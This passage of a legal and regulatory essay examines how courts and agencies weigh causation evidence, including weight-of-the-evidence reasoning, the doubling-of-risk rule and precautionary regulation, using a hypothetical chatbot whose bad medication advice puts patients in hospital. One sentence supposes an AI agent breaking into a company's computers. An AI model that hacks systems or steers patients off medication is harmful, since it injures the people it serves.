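Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony, but some judges applied it loosely. They left it to the jury to decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied the method properly. The 2023 amendment makes explicit that the side offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. It also requires judges to check that the opinion reflects a reliable application of the method, which is meant to stop experts from overstating their results. For example, an expert whose technique can place a phone only within a general area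 should not testify to its exact location.

The amendment did not raise the standard of proof, because *Daubert* had already used preponderance of the evidence. The judge also does not have to find that the expert is right. The National Academies explain that two experts can reach opposite conclusions by reliable methods, and that both can testify. But excluding an expert can decide a case, because a plaintiff whose only expert on causation is excluded usually loses without a trial.

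A regulator has less need than a court to exclude weak expert testimony before weighing it. Some appeals courts apply *Daubert* more flexibly when a judge sits without a jury, reasoning that the judge can give weak testimony little weight. Agency officials can do the same, and they can usually commission more tests instead of choosing between two paid experts. They should still ask *Daubert*'s questions, but they don't have to discard evidence just because the answers are incomplete.

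### One study at a time or all together

Justice Stevens, dissenting in part in *Joiner*, thought the majority was wrong to reject the studies one by one when the experts' argument rested on all of them together. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a similar view in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011).

The plaintiff had a rare leukemia and blamed benzene in products he had used at work. According to Tortini's *Reference Manual’s Chapter on Expert Witness Testimony Admissibility* (2026), the trial judge heard from experts on both sides over four days and then excluded the plaintiff's expert on general causation. The First Circuit reversed, holding that the expert could use a "weight of the evidence" approach, which it described in six steps. The scientist identifies an association, considers possible explanations, ranks them by plausibility, looks for evidence that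 would distinguish them, considers everything relevant, and uses professional judgment to choose the best explanation. The First Circuit found that the trial judge was wrong to reason that the evidence as a whole could not be enough because no single line of it was. It also noted that the disease's rarity would have made a statistically significant study very difficult to conduct.

The chatbot example shows why the First Circuit's view was reasonable. Suppose again that there is a 10 percent chance that the chatbot triples the risk of hospital admission. Suppose also that the results of the tests on simulated patients are three times as likely if the chatbot triples the risk as they are if it has no effect, and that the hospital reports are twice as likely. The university team's early figures, six admissions against two, have a likelihood ratio of 2.8.

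| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | 3 | 25% |
| Hospital reports | 2 | 18% |
| Early university figures | 2.8 | 24% |
| All three, if independent | 16.8 | 65% |

No single item raises the probability of harm above 50 percent, but the three together do. A decision-maker who required each item to prove the case alone would dismiss a danger that is probably real. *Joiner* may still be right on its facts. If each piece of evidence is equally likely whether or not the substance is harmful, each likelihood ratio is 1, and so is their product. The justices' underlying disagreement was over whether Joiner's studies were weak evidence or no evidence.

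The approach can go wrong if the expert counts the same evidence twice or leaves some out. If some patients in the hospital reports are also among the six admissions in the university study, the two sources are not independent, and dropping the reports lowers the probability to 48 percent. If the expert has left out a fourth study that points the other way, with a likelihood ratio of 0.3, adding it to all three lowers the probability to 36 percent. An expert relying on professional judgment could easily make either mistake, and a reader of the final opinion may not be able to see it.

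Nathan Schachtman, a defense lawyer, goes further in Tortini's *The Reference Manual’s Chapter on Expert Witness Testimony Admissibility* (2026), arguing that *Joiner* had already rejected the weight-of-the-evidence approach and that *Milward* revived it improperly. The National Academies read *Joiner* more narrowly. In their reading, the majority did not directly address Stevens's argument and found too little support in the particular studies. Later courts have accepted the approach in principle but scrutinized how experts apply it. In litigation over the antidepressant Zoloft, for instance, the Third Circuit assumed that the expert's methods were generally reliable but excluded his testimony because he had not applied them reliably.

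The dispute continued in July 2026, when the Second Circuit decided *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co*, a case brought by parents who said that taking the painkiller acetaminophen in pregnancy could cause autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The trial judge had excluded their experts and dismissed the claims. The Second Circuit upheld the exclusion of two experts but held that she should not have excluded three others, and so revived more than 500 lawsuits, according to Claims Journal's *US Appeals Court Revives Hundreds of Private Lawsuits Linking Tylenol to Autism* (2026). The court told judges to "strike a middle-ground" when they examine how experts apply accepted methods, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen*.

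Schachtman objects in Tortini's *Acetaminophen Part 5* (2026) that the Second Circuit itself called any causal relationship "quite uncertain", and asks how an expert could then have had sufficient data to assert one. He also points out that Hill meant his viewpoints only for an association "beyond what we would care to attribute to the play of chance". The leading expert's published review of the question claimed an association, not causation. This last point is troubling, since the cases that followed *Daubert* call for experts to be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary work. But uncertainty about the answer doesn't by itself make a method unreliable, and the Second Circuit was deciding only who could testify.

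Combining the evidence is the better approach for a regulator, provided the regulator decides which studies count before it knows their results. It should also include studies that favor the developer and record where two sources share the same patients or test conversations. These steps would answer most of the objections to *Milward* without returning to the approach in *Brock*.

### Causation without group studies

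A group study is sometimes unnecessary, because a few harms have a "signature", meaning they almost never occur without one particular cause. The American Law Institute gives two examples: asbestosis, a lung disease caused by breathing in asbestos, and a vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who took the synthetic hormone DES. Diagnosing such a disease largely establishes both general and specific causation.

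An AI signature would have to be something people rarely get from any other source. If a patient arrives in hospital after following a bizarre dosing schedule whose only known source is the chatbot's log, investigators don't need a comparison group to see where the schedule came from. Most suspected AI harms, including stopping medication, are less distinctive.

When there is no signature, courts are wary of individual cases because case reports usually lack a comparison group and often don't rule out other causes. Timing alone is also weak evidence. In one case described by the National Academies, a man took about 30 ibuprofen tablets over a month and then developed severe kidney disease. His experts relied on his previous good health and the timing, and the judge excluded their testimony because no study had linked ibuprofen to that disease.

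A known mechanism can make the timing much more persuasive. Another plaintiff developed lupus, an immune disorder, after collagen injections. No study showed that the injections caused lupus, but there was evidence that they made the body produce antibodies typical of the disease. The Ninth Circuit held that her expert could testify.

The American Law Institute lists several kinds of evidence that, if they fit together, can excuse a plaintiff from proving general causation separately. They include:

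- a good explanation of the mechanism
- a short delay between exposure and an acute reaction
- the elimination of other known causes
- improvement when exposure stops, and a return of symptoms when it resumes

There should also be a reasonable explanation for the lack of other evidence, and no evidence that the substance is harmless.

Some AI harms meet these conditions easily. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the logs may record each command and the damage that followed seconds later. Like a leg broken in a car crash, and unlike a cancer, such damage can be traced to its cause without an epidemiological study. It is harder to tell whether an AI caused a patient to stop taking medication, since the patient might have stopped anyway.

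Doctors call stopping an exposure "dechallenge" and resuming it "rechallenge". With an AI model, dechallenge is a rollback, in which the developer returns users to an earlier model, and rechallenge is releasing the newer model again. If hospital admissions rose after an update, fell after the rollback and rose again after the re-release, there would be strong reason to suspect the update.

The second rise greatly strengthens the evidence that the update is the cause. Suppose that a fall this large and a rise this large would each happen by coincidence in one month out of ten, but that both are almost certain if the update is the cause. If the probability that the update is the cause starts at 10 percent, the fall alone raises it to 53 percent. The fall and the second rise together raise it to 92 percent, if the two coincidences are independent.

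Other things may change when a developer rolls back a chatbot or re-releases it. A rollback often comes with publicity, which could make patients more careful, and a re-release could bring more reports because doctors are now looking for the problem. The developer might also change the chatbot's filters or standing instructions. And a rollback tests only the difference between two versions. If the older model gives the same bad advice somewhat less often, hospital admissions may hardly change even though both versions are harmful.

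Re-releasing a model that may be putting people in hospital would also be hard to justify. Running both versions on the same simulated patients would be a safer partial substitute, since it would show whether the update made the bad advice more common.

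## The doubling-of-risk rule and the dispute over it

Suppose further research rules out confounding, and everyone accepts that the chatbot tripled the risk of hospital admission. One of the 30 users admitted to hospital then sues the developer. General causation is established, but she must still show that the chatbot more likely than not caused her own admission. The background rate predicts 10 of the 30 admissions, and the study cannot show whether hers is one of those or one of the 20 extra. To deal with this problem, many American courts ask whether the exposure more than doubled the risk.

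### Where the number two comes from

The rule starts from the attributable fraction, (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk. If nothing distinguishes the extra cases from the others, this fraction is also the chance that any one case is an extra one. That chance exceeds 50 percent when RR is greater than 2.

| Relative risk | Cases for every 10 in the background | Extra cases | Probability of causation |
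|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 90% |

At exactly 2 the evidence is evenly balanced, so a claimant who bears the burden of persuasion loses.

Green and colleagues grant that this reasoning has "a certain logic as far as it goes", but they list several assumptions behind it:

- **The exposure really causes the harm.** If confounding produced the relative risk of 3, the formula's 67 percent is meaningless.
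- **The estimate is accurate.** With 30 admissions against 10, the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the values that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 1.5 to 6.1. The probability of causation could therefore be anywhere from 32 to 84 percent.
- **The claimant resembles the people in the study.** A study of people who smoked half a pack a day for 20 years is a poor guide to someone who smoked two packs a day for 30.
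- **The exposure acts independently of other causes.** In the standard example, smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but the two together multiply it by 50 or more. Neither figure alone gives the right probability for an asbestos worker who smokes.
- **The exposure creates new cases.** The formula fails if it merely hastens harm that would have come anyway, or if it also protects some people.

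The third assumption is hard to satisfy because a relative risk is an average. Green and colleagues cite an example in which a relative risk of about 1.5 is the average of a fivefold risk for a tenth of the population and a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else. The probability of causation is then 80 percent for the susceptible people and 9 percent for the rest. The formula gives 33 percent, which is correct for the group as a whole but not for any individual in it.

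### How courts use it

The Bendectin families finally lost because of this arithmetic. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1995), the Ninth Circuit judges were inclined to give most of the families' experts another chance to explain their methods. But California law required proof that Bendectin more likely than not caused the children's limb defects, and the judges took that to mean the drug had to have more than doubled the risk. Such defects occur in about one birth in 1,000 anyway, so the families needed to show a rate above two in 1,000 among women who took the drug. None of their experts on group studies would say the rate was that high.

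Judge Alex Kozinski wrote for the Ninth Circuit that a relative risk below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation". That is too strong, since a relative risk of 1.5 is still some evidence for the claimant. Kozinski was more careful in his footnotes. In one, the court accepted that a claimant could combine a relative risk below 2 with other evidence about herself, which these families had not tried to do.

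Texas has a stricter version, which its Supreme Court adopted in *Havner*, a 1997 Bendectin case, and restated in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al.* (2011). In *Havner*, the court imagined a disease that strikes 6 people in 1,000 without any drug. If 9 in 1,000 get it while taking the drug, other causes still account for most of the cases. The drug becomes the more likely cause of any one case only when the rate passes 12 in 1,000. A Texas claimant who relies on group studies needs at least two sound ones that show a statistically significant doubling of risk. She must also resemble the people in those studies and exclude other plausible causes with reasonable certainty.

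In *Havner*, the Supreme Court of Texas had added that a relative risk above 2 was not a "litmus test". The family suing Merck took this to mean that they could rely on the evidence as a whole. The court replied that it had meant that a doubling of risk might not be enough, but that a claimant who relied on group studies had to show one.

The Texas rule has two problems. First, the court requires a doubling of risk to show *general* causation, but any real increase should be enough for that, including the rise from 6 to 9 in 1,000 in the court's own example. Second, "statistically significant doubling" is ambiguous. It could mean that the best estimate must exceed 2 and the result must differ significantly from no effect, which is true of the chatbot study, or that the whole confidence interval must lie above 2, which is not.

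Other judges have treated a doubling of risk as enough for the claimant to win. In 1976 the U.S. government vaccinated millions of people against swine flu, and some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Schachtman Law's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence on Relative Risk Greater Than Two*, which lists dozens of decisions on the rule, quotes a federal judge in *Cook v. United States* (1982). The judge held that a relative risk above 2 met the claimant's burden, but he calculated it for people who fell ill within the same period after vaccination. In another case that year, the government won partly because of the relative risk for a claimant whose symptoms began 17 weeks after the injection. A court hearing the chatbot case would also have to choose a period, because the relative risk might be 8 in the week after a conversation about medication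 and 1.3 over the following year.

The New Jersey courts took a third approach. Thomas Landrigan's estate blamed asbestos for his fatal colon cancer. The defense accepted a relative risk of 1.5 for the sake of argument, and the trial judge ruled that no reasonable jury could find for the estate. The New Jersey Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Landrigan v. Celotex Corp.* (1992). In a passage reproduced in Schachtman Law's *Landrigan v. The Celotex Corporation, Revisited*, the court explained that a relative risk of 2 is "not so much a password to a finding of causation" as one item for a judge to consider when assessing an expert's method. The American Law Institute's Restatement similarly calls a fixed threshold "usually inappropriate" because other evidence about the claimant may make causation more or less likely.

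The choice of approach can decide a case. In 2002, an English judge hearing a lawsuit over contraceptive pills found that the most likely relative risk was 1.7. The claimants lost because they had accepted that they needed more than 2, although the formula would attribute 41 percent of their injuries to the pills if the link was causal. In 2011, an Ontario judge in a medical malpractice case also had a ratio of 1.7, but found for the claimants after considering other evidence. Schachtman, who compiled the list, dismisses that other evidence as speculation.

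The UK Supreme Court considered the rule in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). Enid Costello had died of mesothelioma, and asbestos at the factory where she worked had raised her risk by 18 percent over the risk from ordinary air. Under the formula, the probability that the factory's asbestos caused her disease was 15 percent. Her daughter won anyway, because English law has a special rule for mesothelioma that makes an employer liable for materially increasing the risk. The justices refused to add a doubling requirement to that special rule.

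The judges disagreed about what statistics can prove in other cases. Lord Phillips saw no objection in principle to using group studies to show that one cause was "more than twice as likely as all the others put together". Taken literally, this test is stricter than doubling, because a cause twice as likely as all the others combined has a probability of two thirds, which requires a relative risk of 3. Lord Rodger and Lord Dyson distinguished the probability that something caused an injury from the fact that it did.

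South Korea's Supreme Court went further when it rejected claims by smokers with lung cancer. It reasoned that lung cancer is a "non-specific" disease with many causes, so smokers' higher risk does not necessarily mean that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, objects that this reasoning is correct only if the law requires certainty. If smokers are 20 times as likely to get lung cancer, then of 20 smokers who have it, on average only one would have got it without smoking. For a typical smoker with the disease, the probability that smoking caused it is therefore at least 95 percent.

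Broadbent also rejects the distinction between specific and non-specific diseases. Cholera is defined by its cause, a particular bacterium, but if someone drinks dirty water and dies of fever and diarrhea before anyone tests for the bacterium, a court has to infer the cause from probabilities, just as it does with lung cancer. His argument is convincing at a relative risk of 20. The disputed cases are those close to 2, where his words "at least" matter.

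### Why the formula gives only a lower bound

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the 1980s that the formula can badly understate the probability of causation. It counts only the cases that would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. It therefore leaves out a death that the exposure brought forward but that would have happened later in the study anyway, even though the exposure harmed that person.

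Morfeld (2004), in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, explains their argument with imaginary pairs of twins who are alike in everything except the exposure. In a group of 40 such pairs, one unexposed twin might die at each age from 61 to 100. If the exposure shortens each of the other twins' lives by exactly five years, one exposed twin dies at each age from 56 to 95.

| Study ends at age | Exposed twins dead | Unexposed twins dead | Relative risk | Formula's probability of causation |
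|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 50% |
| 70 | 15 | 10 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 80 | 25 | 20 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 100 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 0% |

The exposure shortened all 40 lives, so the true probability is 100 percent in every row. But the formula gives a lower probability the longer the study runs, and once everyone has died, the exposure looks harmless.

Comparing death rates year by year doesn't solve the problem. At age 70, one of the 26 surviving exposed twins dies, and so does one of the 31 surviving unexposed twins. That gives a relative risk of 1.19 and a probability of causation of 16 percent.

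The same death records fit a different story. Perhaps the exposure killed five people at ages 56 to 60 who would otherwise have lived to between 96 and 100, and did nothing to the other 35. The total loss is still 200 years of life, but it falls on 5 people instead of 40. In this version the formula is exactly right in the first three rows. Nobody could tell the two stories apart without knowing who was whose twin, and real studies have no such twins. Morfeld shows that if the exposure never prolongs anyone's life, researchers can estimate the total years lost. But they can't estimate how those years were divided among people without assumptions they cannot test.

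A chatbot could easily hasten harm in this way. A patient who is tired of the side effects might have stopped taking his tablets in June, but stops in March because the chatbot told him to. If stopping in either month would have put him in hospital, a study of the whole year counts one admission in both cases.

Chatbots can also violate the assumption that the exposure protects nobody. Suppose that 10 patients in a group would have ended up in hospital without the chatbot. It keeps four of them out by persuading them to stay on their tablets, but puts 14 others in. Admissions rise from 10 to 20, so the relative risk is 2 and the formula gives 50 percent as the share the chatbot caused. The true share is 14 of the 20, or 70 percent. A product that gives good advice to many people and bad advice to some is quite likely to both prevent and cause harm, which is less of a concern with asbestos.

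Schachtman replies that modern studies can detect hastening because they record when people fall ill. That is true of groups, but as the twins show, the timing of deaths cannot reveal whether many people lost a little time or a few lost a lot. He also replies that a defendant who only hastened an injury owes less in damages. This is fair, but a court that requires a doubling of risk may reject the claim before it considers damages.

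If the study is sound and the claimant is typical of the people in it, a relative risk above 2 shows that causation is more likely than not. A relative risk below 2 doesn't show the opposite, and Broadbent concludes that the group evidence alone then leaves the question open. So there is a reasonable argument for treating a doubling of risk as enough, but a much weaker one for requiring it.

### The defense of a threshold

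Defenders of the rule can answer that this argument depends on the study's relative risk being accurate, and small relative risks often aren't. Suppose that living alone quadruples a patient's risk of hospital admission. If 40 percent of chatbot users and 15 percent of non-users live alone, a harmless chatbot will appear to raise the risk by half. For the same trait to produce a relative risk of 3, about 97 percent of users and only 10 percent of non-users would have to live alone, a difference researchers would surely notice.

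The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark make this argument in an article on the swine flu vaccine. Green and colleagues quote their warning that when the relative risk is near 2, bias and confounding "may be serious, perhaps intractable". Some epidemiologists have wanted a relative risk of 3 before taking an association seriously.

This is a good reason to distrust weak associations, but it doesn't justify a threshold of exactly two. It weakens a claim based on a relative risk of 2.2 almost as much as one based on 1.8. Its force also depends on the study's design. Confounding is a much smaller worry in a large randomized trial, where chance decides who gets the drug, so a relative risk of 1.5 may be credible. Yet the Supreme Court of Texas applied the doubling requirement to clinical trials of Merck's painkiller Vioxx, reasoning that a better study doesn't change what its result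 means. On that reasoning, only the arithmetic supports the requirement, so the lower-bound objection applies in full.

AI testers can often randomize, for example by assigning users to the old or the new version of a chatbot. If such an experiment found a relative risk of 1.5, the developer could not plausibly blame the difference on lonelier users.

The other defense is that defendants need some limit. Without one, a company whose product caused a few extra cases of a common disease could owe damages to everyone who has the disease. With 10 background admissions, the doubling rule works out like this:

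| Relative risk | Admissions among users | Caused by the chatbot | Developer pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 21 | 11 | 21 |

The rule sets a crude limit. A small change in the estimate moves the developer from paying nothing to paying for nearly twice the harm it did. Kozinski conceded that some people injured by a drug would get nothing under the rule, but thought that "unfairness is inevitable when our tools for detecting causation are imperfect".

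It may be less inevitable than he thought, because Judge Richard Posner and others have proposed paying each claimant in proportion to the probability of causation. At a relative risk of 1.5, each of 15 claimants would receive a third of full damages. The developer would pay a total equal to full damages for five injuries, the number it caused if the formula is right. Green and colleagues reported that courts had not adopted this approach in toxic substance cases as of 2011.

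### Statistics and the individual

Some critics object to deciding a person's case on group figures, however high the relative risk. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organizer sues a spectator chosen at random and has no other evidence. This spectator is more likely than not to have sneaked in, with a probability of 50.1 percent. But few people think the organizer should win, especially since the same argument would work against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

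One explanation is that the organizer's figure would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid, whereas an eyewitness's testimony that the man climbed the fence probably depends on what he did. A relative risk is like the organizer's figure, because the chatbot's relative risk would still be 3 if the woman who is suing had stopped her tablets for some other reason. Lord Mance had a similar worry in *Sienkiewicz*, where he wrote that the law "should not treat people and even companies as statistics", though he accepted group studies alongside evidence specific to the claimant.

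The objection has some force, but if courts accepted it in full, many people with real injuries could never win. No one can observe the same person both with and without an exposure. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) gives the rare exception of a bullet that investigators match to a particular gun. Even then, the victim might have died of heart failure at the moment of the shot, although an autopsy could check that. Most diseases leave no comparable physical evidence. A doctor who testifies that a chemical caused a patient's cancer is also relying on what happened to other patients. Schachtman, who usually argues for defendants, warns that rejecting group averages when they are the only evidence would lead to "evidentiary nihilism", and points out that claimants often have nothing else.

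The objection is more persuasive when someone could have obtained better evidence. The rodeo organizer could have issued tickets and checked them. A chatbot's developer may have the transcript of the conversation, so a court has good reason to ask for it before relying on averages.

Evidence about the claimant can be combined with the group figure quite simply. The formula implies that the odds of causation (the chance that the exposure was the cause, divided by the chance that it wasn't) equal RR − 1. Multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio of the individual evidence, and the result is the new odds:

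odds of causation = (RR − 1) × likelihood ratio

So a claimant with a relative risk of 1.5 needs individual evidence that is more than twice as likely if the exposure was the cause as if it was not. With a relative risk of 1.2, that evidence must be more than five times as likely.

A hypothetical patient has a relative risk of 1.5, so the odds that the chatbot caused him to stop taking his tablets start at 0.5. He had no complaints about them until the chatbot told him to stop, and he stopped that evening. If this history is five times as likely when the chatbot was the cause, the odds rise to 2.5 and the probability rises from 33 to 71 percent. Another patient has a relative risk of 3, but a week before she first used the chatbot, she told her sister she was going to quit. If that is four times as likely when the chatbot was not the cause, her probability falls from 67 to 33 percent. A strict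 doubling rule would wrongly dismiss his case and favor hers.

Experts often do this informally by ruling out other causes, a method that courts call differential diagnosis. Green and colleagues give the example of a disease that is half genetic. If a claimant does not have the gene, they suggest, a relative risk just above 1.5 might be enough. At a relative risk of 1.5, 10 of every 15 cases are background cases, and 5 of those 10 are genetic. Excluding the genetic cases leaves 5 background cases and 5 extra ones, so the odds are even.

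Schachtman objects that the claimant would need a study of people without the gene. He has a point, because the calculation assumes that the exposure adds the same number of cases whether or not people have the gene, and that few people have it. If the exposure instead raises everyone's risk by half, the 5 non-genetic background cases become 7.5. The relative risk for people without the gene is still 1.5, so ruling out the gene doesn't help the claimant.

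The method also works only when doctors know most of the competing causes, and they do not for most birth defects. It may work better when patients stop taking medication, because the usual reasons, such as cost, side effects and forgetfulness, are well known and investigators can ask about them.

### A rule for compensating one person

Courts developed the doubling rule to decide whether one defendant should pay one person for an injury that has already happened. Deciding whether a product should stay on the market is different, because it doesn't require knowing what caused any one person's injury. For example, Merck withdrew the drug Vioxx in September 2004, after a clinical trial found significantly more heart attacks and similar events among patients who had taken it for 18 months. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Texas still held that there was not enough evidence that Vioxx had killed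 Leonel Garza, a 71-year-old with a long history of heart disease who had taken it for 25 days.

A regulator that borrowed the rule would also risk confusing two probabilities. The thresholds in a regulator's schedule, such as 20 percent for a required fix, refer to the chance that a behavior is harmful at all, not the probability of causation in one person's case. If excellent studies established that the chatbot raises the risk of admission by half, the chance that it is harmful would be close to 100 percent, while the probability that it caused a given user's admission would be 33 percent. A regulator would be seriously mistaken to conclude from the 33 percent that the case against the chatbot was weak.

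Whether the rule is met also depends on how common the harm already is. Suppose the chatbot causes 20 extra admissions for every 10,000 users in each of two regions. In the first, the background rate is 10 per 10,000, so the relative risk is 3. In the second, where more patients stop their tablets because they cannot afford them, the background rate is 40 per 10,000, so the relative risk is 1.5. Under a doubling requirement, the regulator could act in the first region but not in the second, although the chatbot causes extra admissions at the same rate in both.

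## When health and safety regulators may act before harm is proved

A regulator can estimate the total harm among everyone exposed to a product:

extra harm = people exposed × background rate × (RR − 1)

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot that multiplies their risk of a certain injury by 1.05. Without the chatbot, 10 in every 100,000 people suffer this injury each year, so we would expect 100,000 injuries a year among the users. The chatbot adds 5,000. But the probability that it caused any one user's injury is only 0.05/1.05, or 4.8 percent. The first row below shows this chatbot, and the second shows a niche product with a much higher relative risk.

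| Users | Background rate per year | Relative risk | Extra injuries per year | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 per 100,000 | 1.05 | 5,000 | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 10 per 100,000 | 3 | 20 | 67% |

A court that required proof of a doubled risk could compensate the niche product's users but none of the chatbot's, although the chatbot injures 250 times as many people. Geistfeld (2001) explains in *Scientific Uncertainty and Causation in Tort Law* that courts give equal weight to deserving claimants and blameless defendants. But a regulator can err by restricting a harmless behavior or by allowing a harmful one, and these errors are seldom equally harmful.

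A 5 percent increase is also hard to detect. Researchers would have to follow about 64 million users and 64 million non-users for a year to have an 80 percent chance of finding it, and confounding could still explain so small a difference. A regulator that insisted on proof might still be waiting when the chatbot left the market. Health and safety agencies can often act sooner, but courts have disagreed about how much evidence they need.

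### Fibers in Lake Superior

In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit heard a case about an iron ore plant in Silver Bay, Minnesota. The plant flushed about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and other towns. The waste and the plant's dust contained fibers that closely resembled a type of asbestos. The federal government, three states and several environmental groups wanted the discharges stopped.

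After 139 days of trial, nobody had shown that the fibers had harmed anyone. Workers who had breathed heavy asbestos dust died of lung cancer at five to eight times the expected rate, but nobody knew how many fibers the people of Silver Bay were breathing, or what level was safe. It was also unclear whether swallowing the fibers was dangerous. A study for the trial court found virtually no fibers from the plant in tissue from Duluth residents who had died.

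Before the results came in, Irving Selikoff, the plaintiffs' main medical witness, had testified that he would venture there was no danger so far if the tissue held no appreciable quantity of fibers. Afterward, the plaintiffs argued that the samples were too small to settle the question. Their objection had some merit, but a regulator should decide what a negative result would mean before it commissions a study.

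The trial court's own expert, Arnold Brown, could not predict that anyone would get cancer, but as a physician he thought that a known human carcinogen should not be in people's drinking water. The Eighth Circuit likewise found that harm was not more likely than not, but that the fibers raised "a reasonable medical concern for the public health". That concern was enough because the federal water pollution law applied to discharges "endangering" health, which the judges took to include potential harm.

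The weakness of the evidence did affect the remedy. The trial judge had ordered an immediate halt to the discharges, which would have closed a plant that employed 3,367 people in 1970 and produced about 12 percent of the country's iron ore. The Eighth Circuit instead gave the company reasonable time to switch to dumping its waste on land. It required immediate steps only against the dust, which it considered the greater threat.

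### Lead in gasoline

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) depended on the meaning of the same word. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health", and the EPA had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in steps over five years. Cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint, so it was almost impossible to isolate the effect of gasoline.

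The EPA combined three kinds of evidence:

- **Calculations.** It treated 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as a warning sign. It calculated that the air in parts of large cities, on top of an average diet, could bring a person to that level.
- **Population studies.** Within a given city, people who breathed more lead tended to have more of it in their blood. These studies could not measure how much lead each person ate.
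- **Laboratory experiments.** Two small experiments on volunteers did account for diet, and the amounts of lead absorbed from the air were close to the EPA's calculations.

The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. A five-to-four majority of the judges rejected both arguments. It held that the EPA needed to find only "a significant risk of harm", and that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm. For example, a 1 percent chance of 12,000 hospital admissions and a 60 percent chance of 200 both mean 120 expected admissions. A regulator that had to show probable harm could act only in the second case.

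The majority also let the EPA rely on "the inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies", much as the First Circuit later did for the leukemia patient in *Milward*. But the majority did not let the agency act on "hunches or wild guesses".

The manufacturers also argued that lead from gasoline had to be dangerous by itself before it could be regulated, and AI developers could easily make the same argument. The majority replied with the example of someone who has 30 micrograms of lead in their blood from food and another 30 from air. Neither amount is dangerous alone, but the total of 60 is. On that reasoning, a regulator could act against a chatbot that tells patients to stop taking their tablets, even if they hear the same advice from videos and online forums. The chatbot's contribution would still have to be significant, and the regulator's case would be stronger if the chatbot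 were the easiest source to fix, as gasoline was for lead.

### Benzene and the size of a risk

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court required more evidence from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which had lowered the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high doses, but OSHA had hardly any evidence about exposures of 10 parts per million or less. The main study, by Dow Chemical, found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2.

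That is a relative risk of 15, and chance alone would produce three or more deaths only about 0.1 percent of the time. The study was still weak evidence, because all three workers had probably handled other suspected carcinogens and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers with much heavier benzene exposure. The researchers who conducted it did not think it proved a link at low doses.

OSHA instead relied on its general policy for carcinogens. Unless someone proved that a safe level existed, it assumed there was none and set the limit as low as industry could manage. It estimated that compliance would require $266 million of investment, up to $205 million in first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that. It also estimated that about 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six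 years. If so, the recurring costs alone would come to about $100 million per death prevented. OSHA rejected his calculation but did not provide one of its own.

Five justices voted to strike down the limit, but did not all agree on why. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of them on the main issue, reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, so OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk. He added, in a part of his opinion that only two colleagues joined, that OSHA had to show this was at least more likely than not. *The Benzene Case*, a law review article about the decision, quotes Stevens telling a lawyer at oral argument, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result."

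Stevens gave two examples to show which risks count as significant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. But if regularly inhaling gasoline vapor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. He left the wide range between them to the agency's judgment and allowed it to use cautious assumptions that had reputable scientific support.

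One of the two markers is a risk per drink, and the other is a risk from regular exposure. If 200 million people each drank five glasses of water a day, a risk of one in a billion per glass would kill about 365 of them a year. The risk from the chatbot that causes 5,000 extra injuries a year among a billion users also depends on the unit. It is 1 in 200,000 per user per year, about 1 in 4,400 over 45 years, and much smaller per conversation. A developer would naturally prefer to quote the risk per conversation, but a regulator should publish the risk to a regular user and the total number of people harmed.

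It is also unclear how Stevens's test applies to an uncertain but very large risk. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a chemical kills one worker in ten and a 60 percent chance that it is harmless. A court could say the agency has not shown that a significant risk is more likely than not. But the agency could reply that a 40 percent chance of a one-in-ten risk is a risk of one in 25, far above the one-in-a-thousand marker. The agency has the better argument, because workers face the danger whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from missing research.

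### Broken wheels

Car regulators can often point to parts that have failed, which is more concrete evidence than a risk. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1975) involved about 200,000 pickup trucks whose wheels could break suddenly. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures. A statistician projected that the government would have found 1,503 failures if it had contacted every owner known to have reported one. General Motors replied that the owners had overloaded their trucks, often with large campers.

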